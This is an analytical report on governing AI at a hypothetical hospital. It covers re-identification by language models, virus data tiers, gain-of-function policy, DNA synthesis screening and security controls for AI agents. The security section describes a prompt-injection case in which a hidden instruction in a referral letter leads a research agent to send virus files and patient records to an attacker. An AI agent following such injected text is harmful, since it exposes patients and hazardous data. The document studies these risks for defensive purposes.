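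Even a de-identification tool that removed every direct identifier would leave details about the patient's life and care. *Clinically Grounded Privacy Evaluation of Medical LMs* (2026) warns that occupation, geography, family relationships and medical history can leave sensitive facts recoverable. In children's cancer care, a named specialist hospital, a rare diagnosis and a treatment date may be enough to identify a child, according to *Institution-Specific LLM Prompting Recovers PHI* (2026). A determined person could always connect such details, but a language model can do so across thousands of notes in an afternoon, even when doctors describe the same facts in different words.

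*PrivMeSA* (2026) sets out a way to measure this danger. The researchers built a system that consults outside specialist models about emergency patients, then had another language model play the attacker. The attacker reads every message to the specialist models, extracts details such as age, mode of arrival, vital signs and main complaint, and searches for matches in a registry of 425,087 visits by 205,504 patients. The researchers count a patient as re-identifiable if ten or fewer people in the registry fit the description. The registry has no names, so the test can't expose a real person.

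Simple arithmetic shows how few details an attacker needs. Suppose a patient's sex fits half the registry, her exact age one in 60, her complaint one in 20 and her blood pressure one in ten. If these details were independent, the number of matching patients would be

205,504 × 1/2 × 1/60 × 1/20 × 1/10 ≈ 9,

which is under the limit. None of the four facts would look like an identifier to a clerk, and the kidney specialist's dosing question needs at least two of them.

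*DIRI*, a 2025 study by John Morris and colleagues, measured how often such an attack works on hospital notes. The researchers redacted notes from Weill Cornell Medicine in New York with three tools, then had a language model work out which patient each note described. The model still picked the right patient for 9% of the notes redacted by the best tool, even though that tool had masked every identifier the researchers found. An attacker needs patient information to compare the notes with, such as a stolen list, so the risk from a single leaked note is lower than 9%. A supplier that held a month of a hospital's requests would have much more to compare.

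HIPAA and the GDPR treat this progress differently. A note that meets Safe Harbor stays outside most of HIPAA unless the hospital actually knows how someone could identify the patient. Under the GDPR, whether a note is anonymous depends on the means someone is reasonably likely to use to identify the patient, including new technology, so a better model can turn anonymous notes back into personal data. Tarnbrook would do well to apply the European standard to its research notes whichever law binds it, and to try to re-identify patients in a sample each time it adopts a much stronger model. When notes are used for treatment, removing too much is also dangerous, since deleting the date of a kidney test to protect privacy may mislead the doctor about the dose.

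### Virus data need a second kind of control

Clinical data can pose a hazard that de-identification does not reduce. Suppose Tarnbrook's virologist sequences a respiratory virus from a patient who stayed infected for months, and records which mutations resisted his antibodies. If she removed his name, privacy law might let her publish the file. But the file would still link changes in the virus to their effects, and a biological AI model needs that link to predict the effect of the next change.

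A model learns much less from a sequence alone than from a sequence paired with measurements of what its mutations do. Chan and colleagues describe deep mutational scanning, in which researchers measure how large numbers of mutations alter a protein. One such study measured how changes to the Covid-19 virus's spike protein affect immune escape. Those results help vaccine makers anticipate new variants, but could also help someone choose mutations that defeat a vaccine. Other researchers trained a model on stability measurements and used it to design more stable versions of a bird flu protein, which are useful for making vaccines. A rule that barred access to all such data would therefore delay some of the best defences against the same viruses.

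In February 2026, researchers proposed a middle course in *Science* called Biosecurity Data Levels, modelled on laboratory safety levels, which require stricter precautions for more dangerous microbes. Most biological data would stay open. The strictest of the five levels would apply to a narrow set of new data that could enable a model to predict or design the most dangerous traits of human viruses. At the levels in between, a repository might check who the user is, or let scientists analyse data in a secure computing system without downloading them.

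Chan and colleagues' broader proposal ties the duties of developers, laboratories and DNA suppliers to what a model can do. They cite a survey of biological AI tools that found no correlation between a tool's potential for misuse and how openly its makers had released it. That finding supports some form of tiering, since riskier tools aren't currently released less openly.

Open-science researchers object that speed and wide access save lives. Chinese scientists published the genome of the Covid-19 virus in January 2020, and vaccine makers began work within days, without having to apply for access. A secure computing system may also shut out a laboratory in Nairobi with a slow connection, even if that laboratory supplied the samples. Nobody can withdraw what is already public. The same survey counted AI tools from 76 countries, so one government's restrictions would cover only part of the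 field. Researchers also don't always know the right level in advance. The Australian mousepox team, for example, would have labelled its planned experiment as pest control.

These objections are strongest for raw sequences during an outbreak, when delay does harm and a model can learn little about the virus's effects from its sequence. They are weaker for large new collections of measurements of what makes a virus spread or escape immunity. Few laboratories produce such data, and the people who need them can usually wait a week for an identity check. Neither side has measured how much such controls would slow research or hinder an attacker. Outsiders put back virus data that Evo 2's developers had left out, which suggests that filtering one model's training data achieves little while the data stay easy to obtain.

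### Sending health data abroad

American law already limits transfers of some biological data for reasons of national security. A Justice Department rule in force since April 2025 restricts transfers of bulk personal data to six "countries of concern": China, Cuba, Iran, North Korea, Russia and Venezuela. Data count as bulk if, over 12 months, they cover more than 100 Americans for human genomes, 1,000 for other large-scale molecular data such as protein profiles, or 10,000 for health data. The rule applies even if the names are removed or the files are encrypted. Its definition of human genetic data excludes data about pathogens, so it does not cover a virologist's measurements of a virus.

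If Tarnbrook sent its 3,000 daily requests to an AI service hosted by a Chinese company, and each concerned a different patient, it would cross the health threshold on the fourth day. A contract with such a supplier is lawful only if the hospital meets federal security requirements designed to keep usable data from the supplier. If the data include more than 100 genomes, the rule prohibits the supplier's access altogether. Running a downloaded Chinese model on Tarnbrook's own server is different, because no data leave the building.

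Whether the rule covers someone depends mainly on where they live and whom they work for. A Chinese citizen who works in Tarnbrook's laboratory in the United States isn't covered, but a contractor who logs in from Shanghai probably is. A hospital can apply this test more easily than the June order on Fable, which was based on nationality. The rule exempts federally funded research and FDA-regulated clinical trials, so a drug company can still run a trial with Chinese sites, but the exemption may not cover a later AI project on the same data.

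European hospitals face a wider restriction, since the GDPR requires a legal basis for sending personal data to any country outside the European Economic Area, including the United States. Suppliers can also store data in one place and process it in another. OpenAI offers both storage and processing within Europe, but only storage in its United Kingdom region, so the model may process a London patient's notes in another country.

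### What Tarnbrook allows

Tarnbrook's privacy officer sorts data by the harm its disclosure could do, and then by whether the supplier has agreed to handle it. Genomes stay in-house because a patient can't change a leaked genome and because the threshold for foreign access is so low. The virologist can still use OpenAI's biology programme to plan experiments, as long as she leaves her respiratory virus measurements out of her questions. She will sometimes get a worse answer because of this rule, and she may ask for an exception when a project needs one.

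| Data | Permitted AI services | Approval |
|---|---|---|
| Published papers and guidelines | Any service under contract | None |
| Identifiable records used for care | Fable 5.2 through the HIPAA-ready API; OpenAI reserve under its healthcare agreement | Privacy officer, once for each new use |
| Research notes with identifiers removed | The same services, or the in-house model if a research contract bars outside suppliers | Privacy officer, after a re-identification test |
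| Patients' genomes | In-house model only | Privacy officer and research ethics board |
| Measurements on harmless gene-therapy viruses | OpenAI's biology programme | Head of the laboratory |
| Respiratory virus sequences linked to their effects | In-house model on a computer with no network connection | Biosafety officer and a second scientist, for each project |
| Program code and security scans, without patient data | Anthropic's Defense Access | Head of security |

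## Governing biological research that uses AI

Tarnbrook's own rules require two people to approve any AI project that uses the hospital's respiratory virus data. American research policy requires much more than this when the virologist alters a virus in the laboratory, but almost nothing when she only models the change on a computer.

### From the scientist to the funder

Suppose the virologist wants federal money to grow a respiratory virus alongside antibodies and see which mutations help it survive. The results could guide a vaccine or help someone defeat one. Under the policy that the United States Government (2026) issued on 20 July, the proposal goes through five steps:

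1. The virologist, as principal investigator (the scientist in charge), decides whether the work could make a biological agent more dangerous and attests to her answer in writing.
2. If it could, she writes an initial analysis of risks and benefits with the hospital's institutional review entity, a committee of at least five life-science experts.
3. A designated hospital official certifies that the application is accurate.
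4. The funding agency checks her answer. If it is considering paying for the work, it asks for a full assessment and a plan to reduce the risks.
5. An independent federal body reviews both documents and makes a recommendation, within 90 days if practicable. The agency then decides.

A separate biosafety committee checks how the laboratory will contain the virus. The National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main American funder of medical research, requires institutions it supports to have such a committee if they work with recombinant or synthetic genetic material. NIH's *Request for Comment* (2026) proposes extending these rules to all biohazards, including unmodified pathogens. The comment period closed on 19 October.

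The July policy lists seven worrying outcomes, including making an agent more harmful or transmissible, helping it resist vaccines or drugs, changing which hosts or tissues it infects, and recreating an extinct agent. If a project seeks one of these outcomes or runs a substantial risk of it, and the result could seriously harm society, the policy classifies the project as dangerous gain-of-function research and bars federal funding. Projects that could *potentially* produce such an outcome may go ahead after the federal review, but the scientists must first change the experiment to keep it within what the policy permits.

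Tarnbrook's gene-therapy group changes which tissues a virus enters, which is on the list. But the virus is harmless, so the change should not endanger society and the group can probably answer no. The virologist's antibody experiment is much harder to classify. Marc Lipsitch, a Stanford epidemiologist who has long argued for tighter control of such work, thinks the policy could prove too loose or too strict, according to 虎嗅网's *美国高风险病原体研究新规为何引发争议* (2026), a Chinese-language report on scientists' reactions.

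After the project is funded, the hospital's committee reviews it at least once a year. If the work may have crossed into the prohibited category, the virologist must stop at once and report it within 24 hours. After a violation, both the virologist and the hospital can lose their federal life-science funding for up to five years.

The first step is the weak point because every later step depends on the scientist's own answer. The funder should catch some mistakes, and the federal body may audit up to 25% of the "no" answers each year. If the funder misses a wrong "no", there is therefore at least a 75% chance that the audit will miss it too.

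### How the American rules changed

In May 2024 the government published a single policy for dual-use research of concern and for pathogens with enhanced pandemic potential, meaning those that someone has made more likely to cause a pandemic. The policy was due to take effect a year later. On 5 May 2025 President Trump signed Executive Order 14292, which suspended federal funding for potentially dangerous gain-of-function research and required officials to revise or replace the 2024 policy. The resulting July 2026 policy replaces the 2024 policy and federal guidance from 2012, 2014 and 2017, and relies on a judgment of risk instead of a list of pathogens.

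Much of the review system is new. The policy set deadlines of 18 October 2026 for establishing the federal review body and 17 November for agencies to issue detailed guidance, although another passage gives the agencies until 16 January 2027. Hospitals and universities also have until 16 January to set up their committees and appoint the certifying official. According to NIH's *USG Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026), projects already flagged as potentially dangerous stay paused until both the review body and the guidance are in place. Tarnbrook should ask its funder whether reviews have started before it plans an experiment around the 90-day target.

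### Work done only on a computer

The 2024 policy encouraged, but did not require, institutions to review computational models that could directly enable someone to design a more dangerous pathogen. The 2026 policy has no equivalent recommendation. It prohibits purely computational research, including research that designs new forms of biological agents, only if a listed foreign country, institution or person is involved. A White House group will monitor developments in AI and biology.

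An institution with federal life-science funding must still check all its life-science projects, including bioinformatics, against the policy's definitions. But the definitions concern research "with a biological agent", and a computer file is not a biological agent. The virologist could therefore check a modelling project, correctly conclude that it does not meet the definitions, and continue the work.

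Suppose she trains a model to predict which mutations let her virus escape antibodies, then publishes it. A year later she applies for funding to make the ten most worrying variants in the laboratory. The policy covers only the second project, because it would create modified viruses, and by then anyone can download the predictions. The biosafety rules leave the same gap, since both the current NIH guidelines and the proposed replacement govern work with physical material. The policy also doesn't require anyone on the hospital's committee to understand AI, and the expertise it lists for the federal body includes cybersecurity but not AI.

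OpenAI's vetting of her project does little to close this gap, because it controls only her use of OpenAI's models, not what she builds and releases herself.

### What binds a privately funded drug company

A drug company that takes no federal money for life-science research does not have to follow the July policy. The government "strongly" encourages it to adopt equivalent reviews and warns that not doing so may affect its later eligibility for federal grants and contracts. The policy acknowledges that Congress would have to pass a law to stop all dangerous gain-of-function research. The Congressional Research Service's *Recent Executive Actions Related to Gain-of-Function Research and Laboratory Biosafety* notes that the 2025 order also called for a strategy on research without federal funding, which earlier policies had not covered. An interagency group is still exploring the options.

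The company must still follow two older sets of rules. The select-agent regulations govern who may hold and work with listed dangerous pathogens and toxins, and export controls restrict sending certain materials and technology abroad. Neither requires a general review of a new model's risks and benefits.

Once the company accepts even one federal life-science grant, it must check all its life-science research, including work it pays for itself, against the definitions and report any potentially dangerous work to its main federal funder every year. The same applies to Tarnbrook, so the virologist could not avoid the hospital's checks by finding a private sponsor. The policy withholds federal money from prohibited work but does not make the same work illegal when it is privately funded.

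### Britain and the World Health Organization

Britain relies more on scientists' own judgment than the United States does, but mentions AI more directly. UK Research and Innovation, the main public research funder, issued a statement in 2025 that lists AI among the technologies with potential for misuse in pathogen research. It encourages researchers to seek independent advice and oversight, and says its funding terms require them to consider misuse. But Hanke, Rath and colleagues (2026), in *Dual-use artificial intelligence and biology*, found no further public information on how the funder applies those terms. British virologists therefore have a clearer prompt than American ones to consider how their AI models could be misused, but no clearer procedure for doing so.

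In its 2022 framework, the World Health Organization asks countries to manage biological risks throughout the life of a project. The framework covers the life sciences broadly, but Zhang (2026), comparing such instruments in *A national framework for managing dual-use research of concern*, notes that it is voluntary and has no means of enforcement. Zhang also rates it the easiest to adapt in poorer countries. A laboratory in Nairobi could use it to design a review committee without copying American funding law. The laboratory would need more specific guidance for work on AI models, and Hanke and colleagues want the organisation to add recommendations on computational research.

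### A review before the model exists

Hanke and colleagues propose that developers of some biological AI models go through a risk-benefit review before training. They cite an analysis of more than 1,100 such models in which fewer than 1.5% had any safeguard against misuse. Developers can leave out dangerous data only before training, and nobody can recall a model's weights once they are published.

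Early review is also more practical for biological AI models than for general-purpose chatbots, which may develop hazardous capabilities that nobody planned. Developers usually build a biological model for a known purpose. For example, researchers built EVEscape to predict viral mutations that evade immunity, so a reviewer could have identified that capability from the proposal.

The framework has five components:

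1. **Trigger.** A review starts if developers can reasonably expect the model to have a capability of concern, such as predicting immune escape or a virus's ability to infect new hosts. It also starts if the training data fall into any of the top four of the five Biosecurity Data Levels, the proposed scheme for restricting sensitive biological data.
2. **Risk review.** The risk score rises with the number, severity and likelihood of those capabilities and the range of pathogens they cover. Reviewers also consider how sensitive the data are, how far the model would surpass existing ones, and how openly the developers plan to release it.
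3. **Benefit review.** The developers describe a near-term use in public health and explain how and when it would come about. Reviewers ask whether a less hazardous method could achieve much the same.
4. **Integration.** Reviewers combine the two scores into an overall assessment that also takes account of considerations they cannot put into numbers.
5. **Mitigation.** They recommend precautions in proportion to the risk. These range from leaving out some data to restricting access or, as a last resort, not building the model.

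### The framework applied to a vaccine model

Suppose Tarnbrook's virologist wants to build a model that designs a viral surface protein for a vaccine. The model would predict which mutations could help the virus evade today's antibodies, so that the vaccine could also protect against future variants. She plans to train it on public sequences and her own unpublished measurements, then publish the weights.

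The project meets both trigger conditions. Predicting immune escape is part of its purpose, and her measurements would probably fall into a restricted data level. The gene-therapy group's model of shell assembly in a harmless virus would probably need no review.

The risk score is reduced because the model covers one kind of virus and its predictions would still need laboratory work to become dangerous. However, the applicant's plan to publish the weights raises the score, as does the fact that her data are unpublished, since nobody else can easily train an equivalent model. The reviewers should also assume that the model will work as intended, because she is requesting funding to achieve that.

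To show the benefit, she would have to name a partner who could test the vaccine designs and say when the tests would happen. The reviewers would ask whether a simpler model, trained only to make the protein more stable, could produce most of the improvement. If it could, much less of the benefit would depend on predicting escape.

Hanke and colleagues leave the formula for combining the benefit and risk scores to future working groups. Subtracting risk from benefit would be a poor choice. Suppose the committee gives the vaccine model 8 out of 10 for benefit and 7 for risk, and gives a program that counts cells in photographs 2 for benefit and 1 for risk. The difference is 1 in both cases, although only the vaccine model could contribute to an epidemic. Tarnbrook should keep the two scores separate and set a maximum risk score that no project may exceed, whatever its benefit.

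The committee could then ask her to split the project. She could train a stability model without the escape measurements and publish it. The escape model would stay in a trusted research environment, a closed computing system in which approved scientists run analyses and a custodian checks the results before they leave. The committee could also require in advance that Tarnbrook offer the stability model only to vetted users if tests show that it predicts successful variants of viruses outside its training data.

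Even with these precautions, closed systems can leak, and someone could retrain the published model on other virus data, as researchers did with Evo 2. The committee should therefore score what the model could do after such retraining.

The framework also has a conflict of interest, because in a university or hospital the scientist who wants to build the model is also the person expected to flag it. Hanke and colleagues suggest at least two independent reviewers per case and an anonymous register of past decisions, which would help committees judge similar models consistently. Tarnbrook's biosafety officer already controls access to the virus data, so she could also start the review whenever someone asks to train a model on the data, and the virologist couldn't skip it.

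### Screening orders for synthetic DNA

Someone who wants to turn a computer design into a working virus or toxin usually needs synthetic DNA, so its suppliers have a chance to prevent misuse after the design stage. A supplier compares each order with "sequences of concern", stretches of DNA linked to dangerous pathogens or toxins, and checks who the customer is. *Improving governance in the age of synthetic biology* (Sabra, Frieß and colleagues, 2026) describes an industry group, the International Gene Synthesis Consortium, whose members apply a common protocol for both checks.

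NTI's *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?* explains that a US policy issued on 5 November 2026 requires anyone with federal life-science funding to buy synthetic DNA and RNA from certified suppliers. These suppliers must screen every order of 50 or more nucleotides (the letters of the genetic code), verify their customers, report suspicious orders and keep records for at least eight years. The federal National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) will test the screening software. The policy takes full effect in October 2027.

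The rule also covers benchtop synthesisers, machines that make DNA inside the laboratory. New machines must not run any job that approved screening software has not authorised, apart from limited offline use. But according to 王 (2026), in *美国出台监管合成DNA的新规定*, the rule does not cover the many machines already in laboratories. The government encourages but does not require manufacturers to offer trade-ins or buy the old machines back. If Tarnbrook has a synthesiser from 2023, it should lock the machine away and log every job.

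Kevin Esvelt of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology welcomes the policy but warns that a would-be attacker could split an order into short pieces and buy them from several suppliers. Gigi Gronvall of Johns Hopkins University points out that scientists can also alter existing DNA without synthesising it from scratch. NIST also has much to do in a short time, without assured funding.

The largest gap is the private market. A drug company with no federal funding can buy from any supplier, and a supplier that serves only such customers has little commercial reason to screen. NTI wants Congress to merge two bipartisan bills, S. 3741 and H.R. 10197, into a law that covers every supplier in the American market. *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point* (Hopkins, 2026) argues that conditions on access to that market could lead foreign suppliers to screen without a treaty.

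AI can weaken the sequence check itself. Hanke and colleagues describe research in which biological AI models designed protein variants that screening software failed to recognise. Software makers patched their products, and the variants were not active enough to function in laboratory tests. These results are reassuring about the designs tested, but better models may produce more active variants, so NIST will need to keep testing screening software against new designs.

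Screening also does less to stop an insider, because an order from Tarnbrook's account looks legitimate. The biosafety officer can tell whether an order belongs to an approved project, which the supplier cannot, so Tarnbrook should have her confirm any order that the supplier flags.

### What virologists said

*Virologist Opinions* (Walsh and Gronvall, 2025) reports interviews with scientists, held between May and July 2024, about rules for biological research that uses AI. It analyses 20 of the interviews, 19 of them with academic virologists. Almost all the interviewees thought no type of experiment should be off-limits on a computer. Some reasoned that the real danger arises in the laboratory, where safety rules already apply. Others accepted some control, suggesting that people who work on certain pathogens should expect no privacy or that some computer experiments belong in a restricted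 system.

The virologists also objected to vague wording. The 2024 policy referred to models that could help design a "novel" agent, and they asked whether that meant a slightly different Covid-19 variant or a virus with an entirely new ability. Most said they would need laboratory evidence to believe that a model could design a novel pathogen. Several doubted that AI would outperform nature at making pathogens more dangerous. They wanted officials to involve virologists while drafting the rules, not only when the draft was ready for comment.

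The interviews are useful evidence of how virologists view the rules they must follow, but not strong evidence of what AI can do. Few of the virologists used AI routinely, and many expected to change their minds. They also spoke before the Evo work on bacteriophage genomes. Walsh and Gronvall approached 84 people and interviewed 21, so those who agreed may have had unusual views.

Requiring laboratory proof is a particular problem for early review. Nobody can test a model that does not exist yet, and making a dangerous virus to check a prediction would create the hazard the review is supposed to prevent. Hanke and colleagues avoid some of this difficulty with their data trigger, because a committee can establish what data a model will be trained on without proving what the model will be able to do.

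### Lost research and the case for earlier review

Virologists have good reason to worry that broad rules will stop useful work. 虎嗅网 reports that the government suspended 40 projects after the 2025 order, about half of them on tuberculosis. Tuberculosis is unlikely to cause a sudden pandemic because it spreads slowly and doctors can treat it. Some of the other suspended work concerned antibodies and did not directly involve altering a pathogen. Gronvall expects the July policy to discourage infectious disease research generally, and other specialists told Infection Control Today that the restrictions could weaken preparation for outbreaks (*Can We Prepare for the Next Pandemic Without Studying Dangerous Pathogens?*, 2026).

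These losses came from suspending laboratory work under a broad definition. They show what happens when officials draw the boundary badly, but not that a short review of a few computer models would do similar damage. The total delay from reviews depends mostly on how many projects meet the trigger. If Tarnbrook starts 40 modelling projects a year, two of them meet the trigger, and each review takes three weeks, the reviews delay research by six project-weeks in total. If the trigger covered every model that handles proteins, and 30 projects met it, the total would be 90 project-weeks.

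The benefit of such a review is also uncertain, since no trial has compared models that went through one with models that did not. A determined developer could also move the work to a country or company that doesn't require review. But the virologist can still publish her model after a three-week delay, whereas she can't take the weights back if the committee discovers a problem after publication. Early review is therefore worthwhile for models that predict immune escape or learn from restricted virus data, provided the committee has to decide by a fixed date. For most other biological models, a one-page check by the biosafety officer should be enough.

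## Governing security, AI agents and decisions that cross departments

Tarnbrook's privacy officer approves uses of patient data, its biosafety officer approves work on dangerous viruses, and its head of security approves access to program code. An AI agent may need all three approvals, because a single account can let it read records, query laboratory systems and run code. Security law applies to such agents, but lawmakers wrote most of it for human users and ordinary software.

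### What security law requires now

The HIPAA Security Rule requires American hospitals, insurers and their suppliers to analyse the risks to electronic patient data accurately and thoroughly, then reduce those risks to a "reasonable and appropriate" level. Device makers have separate duties under section 524B of the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act. Europe similarly has a general security law, the NIS2 Directive, which covers hospitals and many drug companies, and a separate Medical Device Regulation.

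| Law | Who must comply | Patching | Inventory | Incident reports |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HIPAA Security Rule | Hospitals, insurers and their suppliers | No fixed deadline; reduce known risks | No express duty to list every system | Respond and document; suppliers tell the hospital |
| Section 524B | Makers of newer connected devices | Regular updates; as soon as possible for critical flaws | List of each device's software components | A plan for disclosing flaws; other rules cover deaths and injuries |
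| NIS2 Directive | Medium-sized and large hospitals, many drug companies | Handle vulnerabilities; no fixed deadline | Asset management | Warning within 24 hours, fuller notice within 72, final report a month later |
| Medical Device Regulation | Device makers | Security that reflects the state of the art | No express component list | Serious incidents within 15 days, deaths within 10 |

HIPAA leaves a lot to the hospital's judgment. Some of its measures are "addressable", meaning a hospital may choose an equivalent measure, or none, if it documents why the original would be unreasonable. Tarnbrook could violate HIPAA by ignoring a known flaw for a year, but HIPAA sets no specific deadline for patching. It also doesn't expressly require an inventory, though a hospital can hardly analyse the risks to systems it doesn't know about.

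Section 524B covers connected devices whose makers applied for authorisation on or after 29 March 2023, so it doesn't cover a scanner from 2014. The maker must provide patches, but the section doesn't require hospitals to install them. The Food and Drug Administration generally doesn't need to review a patch that only improves security, so most of the delay in releasing one comes from the maker's testing. If a device may have contributed to a patient's death, the hospital must tell the agency and the maker within 10 working days.

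NIS2 works through national laws, so the details vary by country. It requires hospital managers to approve and supervise security measures, and requires countries to have rules that can make managers liable for failures. A German hospital's board therefore can't leave AI agents entirely to the IT department.

The US health department proposed a much more specific Security Rule in January 2025. Hospitals would have 15 days to patch critical flaws and 30 days to patch high-risk ones, with exceptions such as patches that would harm the system. They would also need a written inventory and a network map, both updated at least once a year. The proposal would also end the "addressable" category, according to Clark Hill's *HIPAA Security Rule update delayed until 2027*. Tarnbrook takes 45 days to patch its internal servers, so it would have to patch critical flaws three times as fast.

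None of this is binding yet. According to McDermott's *Final action on HIPAA Security Rule modifications now projected for July 2027* (2026), the department has moved its target for final action from May 2026 to July 2027. The new date is only a projection, because the proposal's status also changed from "final rule stage" to "long term actions" (Davis Wright Tremaine's *HHS updates HIPAA rulemaking timeframes*, 2026). The department received nearly 5,000 comments, and an association of hospital technology executives joined more than 100 healthcare organisations in asking it to withdraw the plan because of the cost and deadlines (Fierce Healthcare's *Feds push back HIPAA security rule overhaul to July 2027*).

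Suppliers of health-record software objected more narrowly that parts of the proposal would require encryption and passwords to follow "authoritative" standards without naming any (EHR Association, *HIPAA Security NPRM “Authoritative Sources”*, 2026). A hospital that complied in January could then fall short in June because an unnamed body had changed its advice.

The current rule still applies during the delay. Paubox's *HHS pushes final HIPAA Security Rule update to 2027* points out that federal enforcement now extends to whether organisations act on the risks they identify. Tarnbrook could therefore get into more trouble than the phrase "long term actions" suggests if it lists a dangerous agent and does nothing about it. GAO's *Department of Health and Human Services* reviewed a separate HIPAA rule on 3 December, but that rule concerns privacy and care coordination, so it doesn't replace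 the stalled security proposal.

### How an agent joins the three risks

In a hypothetical case, Tarnbrook gives its researchers one agent with one account. The agent reads patient records to find suitable cases, looks up stored samples in the laboratory system, and writes and runs programs to analyse them. An outsider sends the hospital a referral letter with a hidden instruction. When the agent reads the letter, it follows the instruction by opening a file of virus measurements and running a short program that sends the file and the patients' records to an address the outsider controls.

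The attacker doesn't need to break in, because the agent already has permission for every step. Someone who stole the agent's key could do the same without writing a letter. The attack by letter depends on three things that the programmer Simon Willison calls the "lethal trifecta": access to private data, exposure to text from strangers, and a way to send information out. Removing any one would stop this theft, but an agent that can't send data out could still change a drug order.

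The hostile sentence could arrive in many ways. The Health Sector Coordinating Council's *Health Industry AI Cyber Governance Framework Implementation Guide* (2026) names clinical notes, patients' intake forms, faxes and PDFs. The Council advises the American government on protecting the health sector, and its guide is voluntary. If an agent reads from *n* sources that may contain hostile text and can use *m* tools, the number of routes from a hostile sentence to a harmful action is

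*n* × *m*.

An agent with three sources and three tools has nine routes from a source to a tool. If Tarnbrook splits the work among three agents that each have one source and one tool and can't pass instructions to one another, only three routes remain.

Agents can also leak data without an attacker. In 2024 an Otter meeting assistant joined an Ontario hospital meeting through a recurring calendar invitation. It transcribed the doctors' discussion of seven patients and emailed a summary to all 65 people on the invitation, some of whom had left the hospital (Bettelheim (2026), in *Health care's emerging risk*). The assistant worked as designed, but the hospital's invitation list was out of date and nobody had decided whether to allow the software in the meeting.

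### Controls on an agent

Each agent needs an identity separate from its users' logins. If the research agent works under the virologist's login, the log won't show whether she or the agent opened a file. HIPAA already requires a unique identifier for each user and a way to record activity. The Council's guide also calls for an audit trail that names both the agent and the person who authorised it.

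Separate identities also limit what a thief can reach, though they give the thief more keys to steal. Suppose each key has an independent 2% chance of theft in a year. With one key for three systems, Tarnbrook has a 2% chance of losing all three. With three keys, the chance of losing at least one rises to

1 − 0.98³ ≈ 5.9%,

but the chance of losing all three drops to 0.02³, or eight in a million. On average the thief reaches the same number of systems either way. Tarnbrook gains because a stolen virus file is less dangerous without the patient records and a computer that can send both out. Real thefts aren't independent, so the hospital should also avoid storing the three keys together.

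Least privilege means giving an agent only the permissions its task requires. In the Council's example, an agent that looks up a patient's medicines should have no credentials for changing orders. The agent also shouldn't be able to create new accounts or widen its own access. Sean Kelly of Imprivata, a company that sells access-management software, told Bettelheim that permissions should expire after a set time. An access key that expires after an hour is of little use to someone who finds it in a program three months later.

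Human approval suits actions that are hard to undo, such as changing a drug order, sending data outside the hospital or buying DNA. But if the research agent makes 240 requests a day and each takes 20 seconds, the reviewer spends 80 minutes approving them and soon stops reading. With six requests a day, the reviewer can study each one for five minutes and finish in half an hour. Each request should show the exact action, including details such as the recipient and the file, because the agent's own summary may repeat an attacker's false explanation.

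Tarnbrook also needs a way to stop the agent. Closing the chat window may leave a program running, so the control should cancel active jobs and revoke the agent's keys. The Council wants more than one person to authorise high-impact uses of the control. That protects against a mistaken or malicious shutdown, but it could delay an urgent one at night. Tarnbrook lets one person on duty pause any research agent and requires two to restart it. For an agent that helps run a ward, pausing must also start a manual procedure that nurses have practised.

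### Unapproved tools and unmonitored agents

These controls don't work on an agent that the security team doesn't know about. Most of the recent evidence on how common such agents are comes from companies that sell software to hospitals, and these companies have an interest in alarming results. Their surveys also asked people about their organisations and didn't inspect the networks.

The most quoted figure on unapproved AI comes from a survey that Vanson Bourne ran for Imprivata. It polled 250 American healthcare leaders responsible for identity security or AI strategy, according to TechTarget's *Shadow AI prevalent, as 72% of health orgs deploy without IT approval* (2026). Of these, 28% said their organisation had deployed agents and another 44% said it was testing them. Separately, 72% said that staff deployed AI tools or agents without formal IT approval "at least sometimes". *Most health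 systems deploy AI tools without formal IT approval* (Gliadkovskaya, 2026) includes that qualification, but some other reports left it out. The 72% figure doesn't measure the share of tools that lack approval, because a hospital with one unapproved note-taking program counts the same as a hospital with fifty unapproved agents.

In the survey, staff at 37% of organisations assigned identities and permissions to agents in an ad hoc or unapproved way. Only 17% of leaders considered their existing approach to identity sufficient without changes, yet 86% were confident that they could see what agents were doing or soon would be able to. Unapproved deployment was more common where there was a chief AI officer (73%) than where there was a chief information officer (54%). This doesn't mean that appointing a chief AI officer causes unapproved deployment, since organisations that do so probably use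 more AI, but it does suggest that the appointment won't solve the problem.

Paubox, which sells secure email, surveyed 151 healthcare leaders about programs that staff build with AI coding assistants. Seven in ten had found such a program handling patient data without the knowledge of IT or security staff (Pogorelec (2026), in *Healthcare can't govern the AI tools it hasn't found yet*). Nearly nine in ten also said that staff always or usually reviewed AI-written code for patient data before it went live, but reviewers see only the code that someone submits.

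Training seems to have had limited effect. In the Paubox survey, 93% of respondents had trained at least some staff in safe use, but the same share said that real patient information reached the assistants at least some of the time. Only half had put a written policy into practice. More than half said AI-generated code had contributed to passwords or keys appearing in the program, where an attacker with a copy of the code would look for them. Paubox recommends using invented data for all test work and building that rule into the tools so that nobody has to remember it.

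In December 2025, Wolters Kluwer, which sells clinical AI, surveyed 256 providers and 262 administrators online about their own behaviour (Wolters Kluwer's *Operating in the dark*). Four in ten had come across unauthorised AI tools at work, 17% had used one, and one in ten had used one for direct patient care (Fierce Healthcare's *57% of healthcare professionals have encountered or used unauthorized AI tools*). The 17% is probably too low, since some people won't admit in a survey to breaking a rule.

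In November the security company DNSFilter also warned that healthcare firms rely on AI systems they don't monitor carefully (Geller (2026), in *Healthcare firms fail to monitor AI tools*). None of the surveys measured how many patients were harmed or compared approved tools with unapproved ones. A hospital can reasonably conclude that its list of AI tools is incomplete, but not that its unapproved tools have already caused a leak.

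### The Coalition for Health AI's working group

In August 2026 the Coalition for Health AI, a nonprofit standards organisation, assembled nearly 100 people from health systems, insurers and industry to work on the security risks of frontier models. MedTech Dive reported that a 14-member council leads the group, which was set up partly because of the release of Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models. The Coalition had launched general AI governance playbooks in May (Pennic, 2026, *Coalition for Health AI (CHAI) Launches In-Depth Governance Playbooks*).

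The group plans a defensive playbook, an offensive playbook and a risk assessment tool, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *8 health system leaders to craft frontier AI cybersecurity playbooks*. In September its members were meeting every other week and still writing, with publication due by the end of the year (Digital Health Insights' *CHAI launches work group to write healthcare cybersecurity playbooks* (2026)). CHAI's chief executive, Brian Anderson, said the work would fail if it addressed only experts at well-funded hospitals. CHAI also says it aims to improve readiness "without adding unnecessary burden".

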